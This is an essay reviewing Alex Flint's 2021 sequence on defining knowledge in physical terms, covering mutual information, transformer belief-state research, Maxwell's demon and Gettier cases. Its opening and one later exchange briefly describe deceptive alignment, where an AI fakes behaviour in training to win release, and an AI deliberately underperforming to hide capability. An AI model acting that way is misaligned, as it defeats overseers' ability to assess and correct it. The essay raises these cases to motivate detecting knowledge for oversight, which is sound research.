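# Alex Flint's literature review on the accumulation of knowledge

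## What question was Flint asking, and what had he already tried?

*The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) is a sequence of six posts about what knowledge is in physical terms. Alex Flint wrote it as an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act in people's interest. He published the posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical companion site. The first post came out on 24 May and the last, a short literature review, on 10 July. The review covers earlier accounts of knowledge in probability theory and formal logic, in philosophers' analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and in an essay on thermodynamics by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI.

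Flint wrote this literature review at the end of his project, though such reviews usually come first. By July he had proposed four definitions of knowledge and given up on each, and he judged other people's accounts by whether they could do what his own could not.

Flint asks how you could test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in one corner of a closed system, meaning one that nothing enters or leaves. The system might be a shipping container with animals, plants and computers active inside. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks the same question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off from one step to the next by a fixed rule. You may inspect every cell, but nobody tells you what code the supposed knowledge is in, where the agent (if there is one) ends and its surroundings begin, or which patterns on the grid are doing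 the computing.

The review also compares an artifact that carries instructions for building advanced technology with an ordinary rock and a video camera that has drifted through the cosmos, recording, since the universe began. The artifact seems to have something that the rock and the camera lack. It cannot simply be more information, since the camera has far more than any inscription. Flint asks what it is in physical terms.

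Flint uses the word "knowledge" more broadly than most people do. A genome has knowledge in this sense, because natural selection has fitted it to the environments where an organism's ancestors lived, and a culture has it too. In both cases, the knowledge gives something the capacity to act effectively towards a goal. Flint told a reader that his target was whatever is both informative and ready for action, and acknowledged that this may stretch the normal meaning of the term.

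### Two motives and a list of requirements

One motive comes from machine learning, where developers do not write out how the finished system will work. They run a large automated search over possible policies (rules that turn observations into actions) and keep what performs well, often with little idea of what goes on inside it. Flint's running example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly builds up a detailed understanding of the people it lives with. Its owner would want to know this, and perhaps switch it off. Asking the machine may not help. In the worst case, a system has worked out that it is in training and picks its outputs to persuade its overseers to release it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. To do that, the system must have knowledge of its own training. A way to recognise knowledge from the system's mechanism, without relying on its reports, could therefore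 expose the deception.

Flint's other motive is dissatisfaction with the agent model. Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, describes it as dividing the world into an agent and an environment. The agent receives observations from the environment and acts on it, following a fixed policy. This works well for a program that plays Atari games, but less well for things that are made of the same stuff as their surroundings and can be altered by them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) had surveyed the difficulties in *Embedded Agency*. A real agent has to fit its model of the world inside that world, and has to reason about itself as a physical part of it. Flint does not want to discard the agent model. In a companion essay, *Beware over use of the agent model*, he calls it a powerful lens, but worries that people who have only one lens cannot tell its flaws from features of what they are looking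 at.

Knowledge looked promising to Flint as a second way to understand agents because a similar approach had already worked for optimization. His earlier essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't require separating the thing that optimizes from the thing it works on. It covers a ball rolling into a valley, a computer converging on the square root of two, and a team of people building a house. Of these, only the builders accumulate knowledge as they go, and Flint suspected that this might distinguish systems that contain an agent from those that don't.

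He based his requirements for a definition on these motives. The definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge. It should imply that anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future accumulates knowledge. It should also be in the language of physics, with no assumptions about the structure of the system inside or outside the region. It may use "agent" and "computer" only if it first defines them in more basic terms, though both can still serve as examples.

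Flint also said he was not looking for a practical method for detecting or limiting knowledge. This makes the task easier, though it may seem odd given his first motive. A test that required thousands of exact re-runs of a shipping container would be acceptable as a definition, even though it would be useless to an engineer.

The second requirement is riskier because it assumes that nothing gains power over its environment without knowledge of it. Flint presents this assumption as his current guess.

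### Knowledge as a match between map and territory

Three of the four definitions treat knowledge as a kind of correspondence between a map, meaning a representation, and the territory it represents. In the simplest version, the map resembles the territory. If marks on a sheet of paper in the container come to match the layout of the container's contents more closely over time, knowledge is accumulating on the paper. Flint suggests measuring the match, without having to understand the map, by pairing the brightness of each point on the map with the brightness of the matching point in the territory and checking whether one predicts the other. The same approach would work for figurines on a table in a military planning room, using their positions instead of brightness.

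It breaks down once the map is a file in computer memory. The file may describe a coastline perfectly, yet the charges in the memory cells look nothing like a coast, and no single snapshot of the machine will reveal the connection. So resemblance is not a necessary condition. (The review's closing summary says that the counterexamples to all three correspondence definitions show them to be insufficient. For this one, the counterexample shows the reverse: it is a case of knowledge that the definition misses.)

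The second definition gets round the problem of codes by looking at many runs of the system instead of one snapshot. Its measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. For two variables X and Y,

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable, which for X is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty in the pair taken together.

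Suppose an object is in one of eight places in the container, each equally likely, and a computer with a camera looks for it. Identifying the place takes three yes-or-no questions, so its entropy, H(X), is 3 bits. Before the search, the computer's memory, Y, is blank in every run, so H(Y) is 0, the joint entropy H(X,Y) is 3, and the mutual information is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. After the search, the memory contains a three-digit binary address that matches the object's place. H(Y) is now 3, but the pair can still take only eight values, so H(X,Y) is still 3 and the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. Any code that gives each place its own pattern in memory yields the same result, and an observer could measure the mutual information without knowing that the system is a computer. If the camera could only distinguish the left half of the container from the right, the mutual information would be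 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit.

The trouble is the computer's case. Light that bounces off the object into the camera also falls on the metal box around the electronics, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. If each of the eight places leaves its own microscopic trace, the box ends up with 3 bits about the object too. By the same reasoning a rock in orbit around the Earth gathers enormous amounts of information about human affairs. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, since the measure takes no account of whether anything can get at the information and use it. (A computer that scans its own circuits causes a separate difficulty, because anything already has complete mutual information with itself.)

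Readers objected to this counterexample in two ways. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, doubted that the case has the information at all. He compared it to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines each digit of a message with a random digit. If A is the message digit, B is the random digit, and C is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, then someone who knows only C still finds A equally likely to be 0 or 1, and needs B to work it out. Light from elsewhere in the container and other disturbances could scramble the object's traces in the same way, so an observer who doesn't know that background would learn little or nothing from the case.

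This is a good objection, and it exposes a gap in the definition. Flint says to set up the container many times with the object in different places, but he doesn't specify what else should change between runs. If everything else repeats exactly, the traces have no noise and the box has its full 3 bits; if the lighting and temperature vary too, it has fewer. The quantity therefore depends on how someone chooses to arrange the runs as well as on the box. But the objection doesn't save the definition. A one-time pad is the extreme case of noise, and in a box with trillions of atoms, much of the ordinary noise may average out. Varma also accepted that someone with firmer expectations about the background would see knowledge accumulating in such traces, as on photographic film.

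A commenter called duck_master accepted the conclusion that the rock holds knowledge, because someone who could examine it atom by atom for long enough would learn about human affairs from it. On this view, how much knowledge an object holds depends on how finely one describes it, and the rock holds much less as an everyday object than as a quantum object. Flint did not dispute that the information could be extracted, but answered that he was looking for "action-readiness". He worries less about a vacuum cleaner that has stored some video of its owners than about one that has worked out human psychology, even if the video contains all the data needed to work it out.

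duck_master then proposed that information is ready for use when its representation is simple enough. Flint doubted that simplicity could be the whole answer. Notches on a piece of wood that track the moon over many nights are a very simple record, and they still do not give anyone what a textbook of Newtonian mechanics gives, even a textbook in a complicated file format. When duck_master suggested measuring knowledge by the bets a system would make, Flint pointed out that a deceptive AI might lose money on purpose to seem less capable than it is. He had no positive account of action-readiness to offer in return, so the exchange fixes what he wanted without supplying it.

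In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021), Flint tried a third definition, using digital abstraction layers to keep mutual information but exclude the stray traces. A digital abstraction layer sorts the detailed physical states of a system into groups, so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. In computer memory, the electrons in a cell can be arranged in countless ways, but the arrangements fall into two groups, "high" and "low", and the highs and lows determine what the machine does next. DNA has four groups of atomic arrangements, the bases A, C, G and T, so each base holds two bits. Most groupings don't allow this kind of prediction. If you sort the states of a Game of Life grid by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells, you can't predict the next set of odds and evens without looking at the individual cells.

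Flint then counted as knowledge only the information in the groups, which he called high-level configurations. This definition includes the information in the computer's memory, the genome and (he thought) the brain, and excludes scattered damage to a metal box. But it also includes the images stored by a recorder. A machine that stores every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model and then deletes them, because processing old observations can't add information about the world. On this definition, turning raw footage into a usable model never increases knowledge and usually reduces it. Flint accepted that the recorder has some knowledge, but not that it has more than the machine that builds the model.

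A reader found a further fault in the mathematics. The definition compares the high-level configuration of the region with the detailed state of the whole system, including the region. But the detailed state determines the high-level configuration, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the high-level configuration. Memory filled with random digits would therefore score as well as memory filled with facts. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this. Comparing the region only with what lies outside it, as he does in his camera computer example, avoids the problem. But it gives up the layer's supposed advantage in handling knowledge that a system has about itself.

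### Knowledge as what guides action

If use is what's missing, perhaps the definition should start there. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, begins with a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first, it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it gathers observations, it settles on one position, and by the time it transmits, it will do very well if the satellite is there and badly if it is anywhere else. Learning has made its performance depend more on how the world is. Flint found this counter-intuitive, since people tend to think of knowledge as making them more flexible. In his human example, someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine copes better in most respects, but would now do worse in a world where search engines give false answers.

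To turn this into a measurement, Flint imagined a kidnapping, in which a system's environment is suddenly swapped for another. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart watches the track ahead and plans its line through a right-hand bend. If the world is frozen as the go-kart enters the bend, and the bend is replaced with a left-hand one, the go-kart will briefly drive worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects a little and carries on will do no worse after the swap. Flint proposed measuring a system's accumulated knowledge as the average drop in its performance across many such swaps, each compared with how it would have done in the new environment from the start. If the crude go-kart also records everything its sensors pick up, it still drives exactly as before, so the recording adds nothing to its measured knowledge.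 Flint wanted this result, and the third definition could not produce it.

The test is in tension with Flint's own requirements. To kidnap something you have to know where it ends and the track begins, and to score its performance you have to know what its goal is. His definition in the language of physics was not supposed to take either for granted. The crude go-kart also poses a problem, because it gets round the course, which looks like weak goal-directed influence, yet by this measure it has no knowledge.

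Another reason Flint gave up the definition was the case of a sailing ship that charts a coastline accurately and then sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, so by the kidnap test no knowledge accumulated on board, even though anyone who had boarded the ship could have watched an accurate map taking shape. A commenter called Pattern saw no great problem, since the crew were acquiring information and then lost it. Flint replied that one can only lose what one had, and connected the case to the vacuum cleaner. If it is building a model of human psychology, he wants to know that whether or not it ever acts on the model. A definition that requires action would miss a system that is still waiting to act.

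One could try to save the proposal by asking how well the crew would have navigated had they survived. Flint answers with the example of a ship heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it. That is not quite convincing, because the kidnap test already relies on events that never happen. Nobody really swaps the bend, so we could also imagine a reader for the chart. It is harder to decide which reader to imagine. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that people call the chart knowledge because they expect a world with sailors who can read charts, and that studying the paper's atoms alone will not give the right answer in every case. One would have to describe the surroundings in terms of who is there and what they believe and want.

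A commenter called johnswentworth offered a model from economics that shows what such a description might look like. A medieval smith would like to treat iron differently according to its composition, but if he cannot tell two kinds apart, he has to treat them alike. His ignorance limits which plans he can follow. A slip of paper whose symbols vary with the iron removes that limit, provided he can act on the symbols. By extension, an unread chart could count as knowledge because of the plans it would make possible, whether or not anyone carries them out. But the model starts with a smith who has choices and purposes, and Flint was trying to avoid starting there. He ended the post wanting a definition that includes knowledge nobody uses or, if there cannot be one, an explanation of why not.

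## What does the review take from probability theory, logic and Yudkowsky's essay on thermodynamics?

Flint sorts earlier work by whether it gives a constructive or a mechanistic account of knowledge. A constructive account lets you build something that acquires knowledge, or acquire it yourself. Flint was looking for a mechanistic account, which would let you recognise knowledge in a physical system that you did not design and have no blueprint for. For example, an engineer could use a constructive account to program a vacuum cleaner to learn about its owners, but the owners would need a mechanistic account to find out whether a vacuum cleaner already in their house had learned about them.

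Probability theory is not usually presented as a definition of knowledge, but Flint points out that it could be. Knowledge would then be an assignment of numbers, called credences, to claims about the world. Each credence lies between 0 and 1, a claim that is certain gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their separate credences. Knowledge accumulates by conditioning on evidence: after learning E, you replace your credence in each claim H with

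P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a credence of 0.3 that its owner is at home. Its microphone picks up footsteps. The probability of this is 0.8 if the owner is in and 0.1 if only the dog is. The overall probability of hearing footsteps, P(E), is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31, so the new credence is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. Hearing a second, independent set of footsteps would raise it to 0.96.

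You could read formal logic in a similar way, as a stock of statements with rules for deriving more. Probability theory doesn't describe this derivation well, because a provable statement is certain and so should have a credence of 1 even before anyone has found a proof. Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes this requirement. It gives provisional credences to unproved mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against these credences while risking only a limited amount.

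Flint sets all of these aside as constructive, meaning that they help people design a machine from scratch but not interpret one that came out of a large automated search. Flint compares probability theory to the assembly manual for a particular desktop computer, which would be a poor definition of computation.

The rules of probability are more general than a manual for one design, because they apply to any consistent reasoner, whatever it is made of. But they don't specify how to get from physics to credences. For example, the axioms don't determine which arrangement of charges in the vacuum cleaner counts as a credence of 0.77 that the owner is at home, and until you have settled that, you can't check whether the machine follows the rules.

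### Looking for Bayesian inference inside a network

Flint accepted that someone might reverse-engineer a neural network and find a program that approximates Bayesian inference, the kind of updating shown above. He expected this to take a lot of work and to need repeating for each case. Researchers have since tried it, mostly with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol, or token, at each step.

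One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. If you know this rule but not where in the cycle you are, you start with a credence of one third in each position. If the first digit you see is a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random one, so you have a credence of two thirds that the fixed 1 comes next and one third that the fixed 0 does. If the next digit is also a 0, the first 0 must have been random, and you can be sure that a 1 will follow. Your credences over the hidden states at any moment make up your belief state.

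Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the tokens of such processes. They calculated the belief state an ideal observer would have after each possible input, and used linear regression to look for it in the network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). For one process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression found very nearly the same fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

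In another process, some belief states give identical predictions for the next token and differ only about later ones. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). So the network carried more information about the future than it needed to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network reaches these belief states by Bayesian updating.

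In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers update beliefs. An ideal observer revises its credences one token at a time, while a transformer's attention heads, which combine information from different positions, work on all the earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers found that the heads add up a separate correction for each earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. A later layer then turns the sum into something close to the ideal belief state. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, a process of elimination across layers, for small transformers that matched exact Bayesian answers to within a fraction of a bit. This is the reverse-engineering Flint had in mind, but it is laborious, and Piotrowski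 and colleagues needed a whole paper to cover one family of three-state processes.

The search for belief states has been easier to scale up than the search for mechanisms. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. They read the belief states from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and when they edited in a different belief state, the models' predictions changed to match it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got closer to ordinary language by steering one model's writing with a hidden variable that moved around a ring of eight states. A smaller model trained on the text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49.

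All of this work depends on knowing the process beforehand, because the researchers calculate the regression's target from the process they built. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) states that its method starts from a specified process instead of inferring an unknown one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, showed that a network trained on five independent hidden processes stores them in about 10 dimensions, while a joint representation would take 242. This makes it more plausible that large networks contain small, separate parts that people could study one by one, but the researchers say finding those parts without guidance will need new tools.

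Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to work without a known process. Levinson searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged in a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that credences over three or four hidden states would form, and tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature could. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of the test. According to the results table, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although the table's caption counts one as passing. One of the five seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson treats the results as preliminary because nobody has data showing what the model's credences about such things should be.

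*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also directly supports the "case by case" view. It compared 12 language models with several known prediction algorithms in 75 settings, and no single algorithm matched the models' behaviour in all of them. It also found information in the earlier layers that later computation bypassed, so being able to read something from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Flint's example of the camera computer raised the same problem, because the computer's metal case was full of unused traces.

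Flint's estimate has held up well. The known-process requirement is less of an obstacle when overseers suspect something specific. For example, if they worry that a network can tell training from deployment, they can collect examples of both and look for a difference in the network's internals. But the vacuum cleaner's owners had no idea that it was studying them, so they would not have known what to look for.

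### Maxwell's demon

Flint also groups most of Yudkowsky's writing on knowledge with the constructive accounts, since it is about how people can reason well or build machines that do. The exception is his 2008 essay, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, which Flint credits as a significant inspiration for the sequence. In it, Yudkowsky argues that the laws of physics rule out forming accurate beliefs about something without observing it.

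The argument depends on Liouville's theorem. Physicists can describe the complete state of a system (the position and momentum of every particle) as one point in a space of many dimensions, 12 for two particles. If you follow all the points in a region of this space forward in time, the region may change shape, but its volume stays the same. In a simplified world with finitely many states, this means that different states never merge. If a closed system could be in any of four states now, it will still have four possible states later. Its entropy, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible states when they are equally likely, therefore cannot fall.

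Entropy can fall in one part of a system if it rises in another. In Yudkowsky's miniature refrigerator, part Y could be in any of four states and part X is in a known state. After they interact, Y is in a known state and X could be in any of four, so 2 bits of uncertainty have moved from Y to X. In practice the total also appears to grow, because people lose track of the details. If all you remember is that X is in one of seven states, you will calculate its entropy as log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits.

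The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a way round the second law. A tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, guards a door between two rooms of gas at the same temperature, and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One room heats up and the other cools down, apparently without any work, and an engine could run on the difference. To sort the molecules, the demon has to know which ones are fast.

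In a four-state version, the gas Y starts in one of four equally likely states, and the demon's memory M, which also has four states, starts in M1. The two middle rows of the table are Yudkowsky's example. Entropies are in bits.

| Stage | Possible joint states | H(M) | H(Y) | I(M;Y) | H(M,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | M1Y1, M1Y2, M1Y3, M1Y4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After looking | M1Y1, M2Y2, M3Y3, M4Y4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
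| After sorting | M1Y1, M2Y1, M3Y1, M4Y1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After erasing | M1Y1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the demon has looked, its memory matches the state of the gas, so it can act differently in each case and always bring the gas to Y1. No two states of the whole system merge, because the demon's memory still differs between them. After the sorting, the memory and the gas no longer share mutual information, because the memory records where the gas used to be and the gas is now in Y1 whatever the memory contains.

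A demon that relies on blind faith will guess right one time in four, but it cannot reliably cool the gas. If its memory is in a random state unrelated to the gas, there are 16 possible joint states. Forcing the gas into Y1 every time would leave only four, one for each state of the memory, and 16 states cannot become four without merging.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, knowing one bit about where a molecule is lets you extract at most kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon's 2 bits yield at most 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon would need about 350 billion billion bits to lift an apple by a metre, which takes about one joule.

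### Where the cost falls, and whether there is one

Yudkowsky concludes that nothing can gain mutual information with something else without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Demons, Engines and the Second Law* (1987), argues that the work is needed at a step other than measurement. In the table, looking turns four joint states into four others, so Liouville's theorem does not require any entropy to move elsewhere. Bennett designed a device to show that measurement can take almost no net work. It traps a single molecule in one half of a cylinder and presses down on both halves. The molecule's pressure holds up one side, so the device tilts and pushes a key to the left or right as a record. Releasing the device returns the work used to press it down.

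When the demon clears its memory for the next round, four states merge into one, as the last row of the table shows. This can only happen if at least 2 bits of entropy go into the surroundings as heat, which cancels the 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules the demon gained. Bennett compares the old record to yesterday's newspaper, which takes up space that someone has to pay to clear.

Yudkowsky mentions this view in passing and calls the difference a matter of words. That is fair for a demon that repeats its cycle indefinitely, since it has to both measure and erase. The difference matters more for Flint's question about accumulation, because a region that starts with plenty of blank memory could fill it with information and, in principle, give off almost no heat. You therefore couldn't detect the accumulation of knowledge by looking for waste heat.

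John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks both sides are wrong. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, argues that information and heat only seem linked because the same formula, −Σ p log p, happens to appear in both theories. In a gas, the probabilities describe a molecule that moves through all its possible states, whereas in a memory the molecule must stay where it is and the probabilities describe only our ignorance of its location. Norton also points to proposed demons that neither learn nor erase anything, such as a spring-loaded trapdoor that only fast molecules can push open. The trapdoor fails because the molecules heat it until it flaps at random.

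Norton argues that Liouville's theorem alone rules out every demon, and that the concept of information adds nothing to the explanation. He also argues that random thermal motion makes the standard calculations irrelevant. Making one step of a molecular machine 20 times more likely to finish than to reverse creates at least k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k. That is more than the k ln 2, or 0.69k, that the demon is supposed to save, and the demon has several steps to complete.

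If Norton is right, Yudkowsky's picture of knowledge as fuel is much less convincing, but Flint's conclusion doesn't depend on that picture. Two things that start out statistically independent stay independent if they never interact, directly or indirectly. A memory that reliably matches the gas must therefore have some physical connection with it, regardless of how much heat the connection produces.

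### Is information necessary for knowledge?

Flint takes from Yudkowsky's essay the claim that information is necessary for knowledge, and adds from his own counterexamples that it is not sufficient. Maxwell's demon also supports the second claim. In principle, anything that can exploit a bit of information can use it to extract kT ln 2 of work, whether the bit is in a computer's memory or in scattered damage to the computer's case. The amount of work is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which information is ready for use.

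The first claim is less secure. One difficulty comes from Flint's own example of a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own circuits. The computer is clearly learning something, but the scan cannot increase its mutual information with itself, which is at its maximum from the start because I(X;X) = H(X).

A reader suggested looking at a part of the computer instead, and this seems right. Suppose the circuits follow one of four designs, the design varies between runs, and the memory starts blank. The mutual information between memory and circuits is 0 before the scan and 2 bits after it. This requires someone to separate the memory from the rest of the computer, but Flint's question already starts with a person pointing at a region, which could be the memory. The example is therefore a problem for comparing a whole system with itself, but not for the claim that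 information is necessary.

As with the metal case, though, the mutual information depends on what varies between runs. If every run used the same computer, it would be 0, no matter how good the diagram was.

A computer that multiplies 127 by 389 and stores the answer, 49,403, can then tell a builder how many tiles to order for 127 rows of 389. It couldn't do this before, and it has made no new observation, but its memory has gained no mutual information with the product. The product is the same in every run, so its entropy is 0 and nothing can have mutual information with it. Even if the two numbers vary, they determine the product, so a memory that contains them already has all the information about it before the calculation.

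Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and set it aside. He says in a parenthesis that knowledge of logical truths does not count as negative entropy, the resource the demon uses, and that his argument holds for reasoners who already know everything that follows logically from what they know. Flint's summary leaves out this restriction.

A narrower claim still holds. A system can have reliable knowledge of something that could have been otherwise, such as the state of a gas or the wiring of a computer, only if it has information about it. This does not imply that knowledge accumulates only when information increases, and Flint's own example of a machine that turns stored images into a model counts against that idea. Of the accounts in this part of the review, only logical induction can account for what the multiplying computer gained, because its credences can change through calculation alone. But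 logical induction is a design for a reasoner, and offers no way to tell whether a machine someone else built has done the multiplication.

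## What does the review make of the philosophical analysis of knowledge, and is its verdict fair?

Philosophers who try to define knowledge usually have people in mind. Flint's main source on their work is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), and he asks readers who know the field better to correct him. The version available to Flint was Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup's 2017 revision, since the next substantial revision came in 2026.

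The entry is about sentences of the form "S knows that p", where S is a person and p is a claim. On the justified true belief (JTB) analysis, S knows that p if p is true, S believes it, and S is justified in believing it. The third condition excludes lucky guesses. If you are sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, you didn't know it would.

Suppose you are looking for water on a hot day and think you see some ahead. It is a mirage, but when you get there you find water under a rock. Your belief was true and you had a good reason for it, but you seem to have been lucky rather than to have known there was water. Flint quotes this case from a 1997 book by George Dreyfus but doesn't mention that it comes from Dharmottara, an Indian philosopher who lived around 770. Such examples are now called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two in 1963 and prompted a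 long search for a better definition of knowledge. According to Ichikawa and Steup, twentieth-century critics of JTB were the first to spell it out, though people often call it the traditional view.

### Five repairs

Flint lists five conditions that philosophers have proposed for knowledge. One, suggested by Michael Clark in 1963, is that you must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This rules out Gettier's own examples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The condition doesn't rule out lucky beliefs that involve no inference. Suppose James looks at a field and sees a perfect robot copy of a dog, which he takes to be real. A real dog is hidden a few feet away, so he is right that there is a dog in the field, but only by luck.

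Robert Nozick (1981) held that you know p only if your belief is sensitive, meaning that you would not believe p if it were false. The belief in the mirage case fails this test, because you would have seen the mirage even if there had been no water. (Flint's go-kart test changes the world after the driver has settled on a plan, whereas Nozick supposes that the world had been different all along.) The best-known difficulty starts from an example that Goldman (1976) made famous in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is one. Saul Kripke added that the real barn might be red and the fakes always green. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is then sensitive, since no fake could have caused it, but his belief that he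 sees a barn is not. Both beliefs seem equally lucky, so sensitivity doesn't identify what is wrong with them.

Ernest Sosa proposed safety instead in 1999, which requires that p be true in all nearby possible situations where you believe it. Juan Comesaña's counterexample involves a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move. One guest nearly comes dressed as a very realistic Michael, then changes his mind. The guest seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have ended up with a false belief. A defender of safety can reply that the costume possibility isn't near enough to count, but then has to explain what "near" means.

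The last two conditions are reliability (the belief comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs) and a causal connection between the fact and the belief. Alvin Goldman defended versions of both. Henry's barn is a counterexample to the simple versions, because his eyesight is reliable and the real barn caused his belief.

Flint lists both as additions to JTB, but their supporters usually meant them to replace justification. The difference matters for his project because something can have reliable processes without being able to give reasons. Fred Dretske, one of those supporters, wanted a definition that would at least allow a frog, a rat, an ape or his dog to know things.

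### Mary's husband and the problem of luck

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski described how to construct a counterexample to any repair of the form JTB plus a condition X, as long as a false belief could meet X. You start with a belief that is justified and meets X but is false, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck.

She used it against Alvin Plantinga, who had required that a person's faculties be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary, who has good eyesight, looks into the living room and concludes that her husband is there, but the man she sees is his brother, who looks very like him. Nothing is wrong with her eyes or the room, since even good eyesight sometimes gets things wrong. Now suppose her husband is also in the room but she hasn't noticed him. Her belief is now true, but she knows no more than she did before.

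The recipe works only if a belief can meet condition X and still be false. A causal condition rules this out, because a belief caused by the fact it describes must be true, so it takes a case like Henry's to defeat that condition. Requiring that the belief not be true merely by luck also rules it out. Zagzebski considered this option, and Peter Unger had proposed a version in 1968.

Flint writes that further counterexamples also defeated this condition, which isn't quite what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Ichikawa and Steup object mainly that the condition is vague, since luck comes in degrees and kinds, and that it is hard to say which kind matters without relying on the idea of knowledge. They do describe someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns from it. That person's beliefs are true by luck in one sense but still count as knowledge. Flint is not far off,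 since the case is a counterexample to a ban on all luck, but Ichikawa and Steup use it to show that the condition needs clarifying. The circularity is the worse fault for Flint's purposes, because a condition you can't apply without already recognising knowledge won't help you find knowledge in a shipping container.

Flint leaves out Sosa's approach, which Ichikawa and Steup think may have better prospects of avoiding the circle. Sosa identifies knowledge with belief that is true because of the believer's skill. He compares a believer to an archer. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. This definition explains Gettier's cases well, but Henry is still a problem, because he used a real ability to recognise barns and got the right answer. Sosa accepts that Henry knows.

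### Flint's complaints

Flint calls the literature "extremely disappointing" as an attempt to find out what knowledge is. He thinks philosophers are fixated on the words "knowledge" and "belief", start from subjects who have beliefs, and spend too much effort mapping possible views. He suspects that the agent model is influencing them without their noticing, and he sees nobody considering another starting point.

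Flint's complaint about mapping stems partly from his choice of source, since an encyclopedia entry is supposed to map views. Two of his examples, "access internalism" and "state internalism", are in the entry. The first is the view that justification depends only on what a person can find by introspection, and the second is that it depends only on the person's internal states generally.

The complaint about words has more merit. Ichikawa and Steup write that some philosophers want to break knowledge itself down into its components, as a chemist would a sample, while others want to analyse the concept, and that many don't make clear which they are doing. Either way, philosophers have mostly tested definitions by asking whether an example seems to be knowledge. At least one philosopher had already objected to the emphasis on language. Munévar argues in *Biology and Gettier's Paradox* (2019)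 that the JTB view wrongly assumes that knowledge must be conscious, explicit and linguistic.

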